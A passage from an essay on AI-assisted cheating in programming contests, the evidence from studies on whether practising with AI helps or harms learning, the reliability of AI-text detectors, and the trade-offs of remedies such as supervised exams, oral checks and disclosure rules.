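Codeforces ratings work much like Elo ratings, so each undetected AI user who finishes above an honest contestant lowers that person's rating. Users have reported many such cases. chenhongrui wrote that seven of the top ten in one second-division round had used AI. _ahat cited a list of cheaters that included 22 of the top 200 in a mid-2025 round. These figures can't show how common cheating is across the site, because users complain about the worst rounds and AI lifts people into the top places. chenhongrui also pointed out that contestants who used AI more discreetly might have gone unnoticed.

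The top division used to be somewhat protected from AI cheating because its problems were too hard for AI. DNR declared this over after a round in which AI had solved at least seven problems, enough for a fast cheat to finish in the top four, and concluded that ratings no longer had much value. One user replied that only 17,000 people had taken part, and expected cheats to lose interest too once ratings stopped impressing anyone. Another user admitted to having cheated for a while, then opened a new account and found the happiness of solving a really hard problem "unmatched". That happiness is close to what MacIntyre meant by a good internal to a practice.

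Evidence of a wider decline is mixed. _ahat counted seven Codeforces rounds in June 2025, down from about 12 a year earlier, but the number of rounds depends on problem setters as well as contestants. michael-hldr, in *Math Contests in Decline?*, recalls that a Canadian computing contest published no results one year because so many entrants had cheated with AI, and suspects that this discouraged later entrants. In the American Mathematics Competitions, entries fell by about 5 per cent in the contest for older students but rose in the one for younger students.

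### Whether practice with AI improves unaided work

Students often use AI for homework, which is more like a chess player's preparation than a game. Whether schools should allow this depends largely on what students can later do without AI.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., PNAS, 2025) reports the best-known experiment. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or computers. The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice problems: notes and textbook only, the same plus a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, or the same plus a tutor version of that chatbot. Teachers had supplied the tutor version with correct solutions and hints, and it was instructed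 not to give the answer away.

| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with notes only | Later exam score, compared with notes only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer, and they did not realise that they had learned less. The tutor version avoided this harm, but while it greatly improved students' practice scores, it produced no measurable gain in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both tools.

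Other trials found that AI can improve learning. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 Harvard physics students study one topic at home with a specially designed AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. Half the students used the tutor for one topic, and the other half used it for the other. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. The students took the tests right after two short lessons, so the tests didn't measure how much they remembered later.

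*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) evaluated a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary school students used a chatbot with a teacher's guidance. On a final test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, they scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than students outside the programme, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. But the other students received no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra teaching time.

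*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found that working programmers learned less when they used AI. Fifty-two people completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for the others, and was not significantly faster at the tasks. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code. Both researchers were working with Anthropic, which sells such assistants, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result.

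The trials differ in age group, subject and quality of teaching, but they mostly fit the explanation that AI helps people learn when it leaves them to do the thinking they need to practise, and harms learning when it does that thinking for them. This may be why practising with aim assistance did not harm players' learning. They still make every aiming movement, whereas a student who copies a solution may do no mathematics at all.

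### Detecting AI in written work

Detection software for text has improved. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on nearly 2,000 human passages and on AI versions of them. The best detector, Pangram, could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5 per cent while catching almost all the AI text. The open-source detector wrongly flagged so many human passages that it was useless. False positive rates may also be much higher for some groups, even if the average is low. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of English exam essays by non-native speakers.

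Even a false-flag rate of 0.5 per cent is high by the standards of chess. A university that checked 20,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 100 of them. A student who handed in 40 honest essays during a degree would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent. Most flags would still be correct, because AI use is common among students. If a fifth of all essays contained AI text and the detector caught 95 per cent of those, about 98 per cent of flags would be correct. That is enough to justify a teacher asking questions, but a university that punished every flagged student would punish many innocent ones.

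Teachers can't easily copy Regan's method, because an essay has no list of possible sentences and no best answer, and the wording an AI produces depends on the prompt. Instead of a rating, they may have only a few of the student's earlier essays. A sudden improvement in a student's writing may also come from learning. A detector can't find help that left no trace in the wording, such as an argument the student took from a chatbot and wrote up unaided.

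Programming contests fall between the two. Codeforces rates each problem so that a contestant with the same rating has about an even chance of solving it. By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 1500 would solve a problem rated 2400 about once in 179 attempts, so solving several in one round would be very suspicious. One user replying to DNR described accounts that fit this pattern, finishing in the hundreds or thousands in lower divisions and then in the top 50 of the highest. But a strong programmer with a new account would look the same, and a correct program does not show who thought of it. Pan and colleagues propose comparing online results with supervised ones, which would help where contestants have both.

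### Comparing the remedies

Supervised exams are the most reliable remedy because they prevent help with ideas as well as wording. They suit skills that a person can show in a few hours with limited materials. They can't easily test whether a student can plan a month of research, so schools that use only supervised exams will stop testing some of what they want to teach.

Oral checks can cover longer projects. A teacher asks the student to explain a choice in an essay or change part of a program on the spot. Students who copied without understanding will struggle, and those who used AI heavily but can explain everything have at least learned something. The main drawback is time, since 15 minutes for each of 200 students takes 50 hours. Some students also explain their own work badly under pressure, so teachers should ask further questions before penalizing a poor answer.

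Disclosing AI help takes almost no effort, and disclosure rules work best when people have no reason to hide the help. Scientists who can use AI freely lose little by reporting it, but students who expect a lower mark for admitting it have a reason to keep quiet. In that case, the rule mainly penalises honest students.

Separate categories let people choose which contest they want, as chess players can choose between FIDE and the ICCF. Organizers still have to enforce the rules, however. AtCoder will have to keep AI out of its division for humans, where using it secretly would give someone a large advantage.

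Rules that allow a limited amount of help are the hardest to enforce when contestants compete at home. Two engine moves can decide a chess game, and one question to an AI can give away the key idea of a programming problem. AtCoder's proposed service would count the official help, much as a lock box can record hours of sonar use. But a contestant could still ask another model on a phone, so a credit limit would be fully reliable only in a supervised room.

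Um_nik, who coordinated a Codeforces round, accepts that some people will cheat with AI and that organisers need not make every problem AI-proof. This attitude is reasonable for a weekend contest, where honest contestants still enjoy solving the problems, but less so for a qualification required to practise medicine.

Schools can sensibly let students use AI for much of their homework and base most of the grade on supervised work and oral checks. Teachers then don't have to police every assignment. Since the Turkish students did not notice that they had learned less, teachers should also give short unaided tests early in a course, while students still have time to change how they study.

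### Where the comparison with games ends

Players accept obstacles because without them there would be no game, but most workers have not agreed to obstacles in their work. Accounting, unlike a game, can still be done without the obstacle of adding up columns by hand. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment by a Microsoft team in which programmers with the AI assistant Copilot finished a task 55.8 per cent faster. Making the work too easy is not a good reason for an employer to forbid such a tool, though protecting customers' data or avoiding errors may be.

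Some people value the way a thing was made. A customer may pay more for a hand-knitted sweater, and a novelist may want to write every sentence unaided. Buyers and makers can choose the slower method in such cases, and a seller who secretly used a machine would deceive the buyer. But these preferences don't justify imposing slow methods on people who only want a warm sweater.

When a chess player makes a weaker move without an engine, the player suffers for it and the opponent benefits. In medicine or engineering, a worse decision made without machine help harms other people. Patients have not agreed to a worse diagnosis so that their doctor can work unaided, and most would refuse if asked.

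Professionals still need some of that skill, if only to notice when a machine is wrong. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, hospitals have a reason to make them practise without AI, but they have to weigh the benefit to future patients against the risk to present ones. Where doctors can practise on recorded cases or simulators, no patient has to receive a worse examination.

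Refusing help can therefore be wrong at work in a way that it almost never is in a game. An angler who leaves a legal sonar at home risks only a lower place. A doctor who, out of pride, switches off a tool that reliably finds cancers the doctor would miss puts the patient at risk. The duty to use the tool depends on it being better for that task and those patients, and a doctor who trusted a poor tool without checking would also be at fault.
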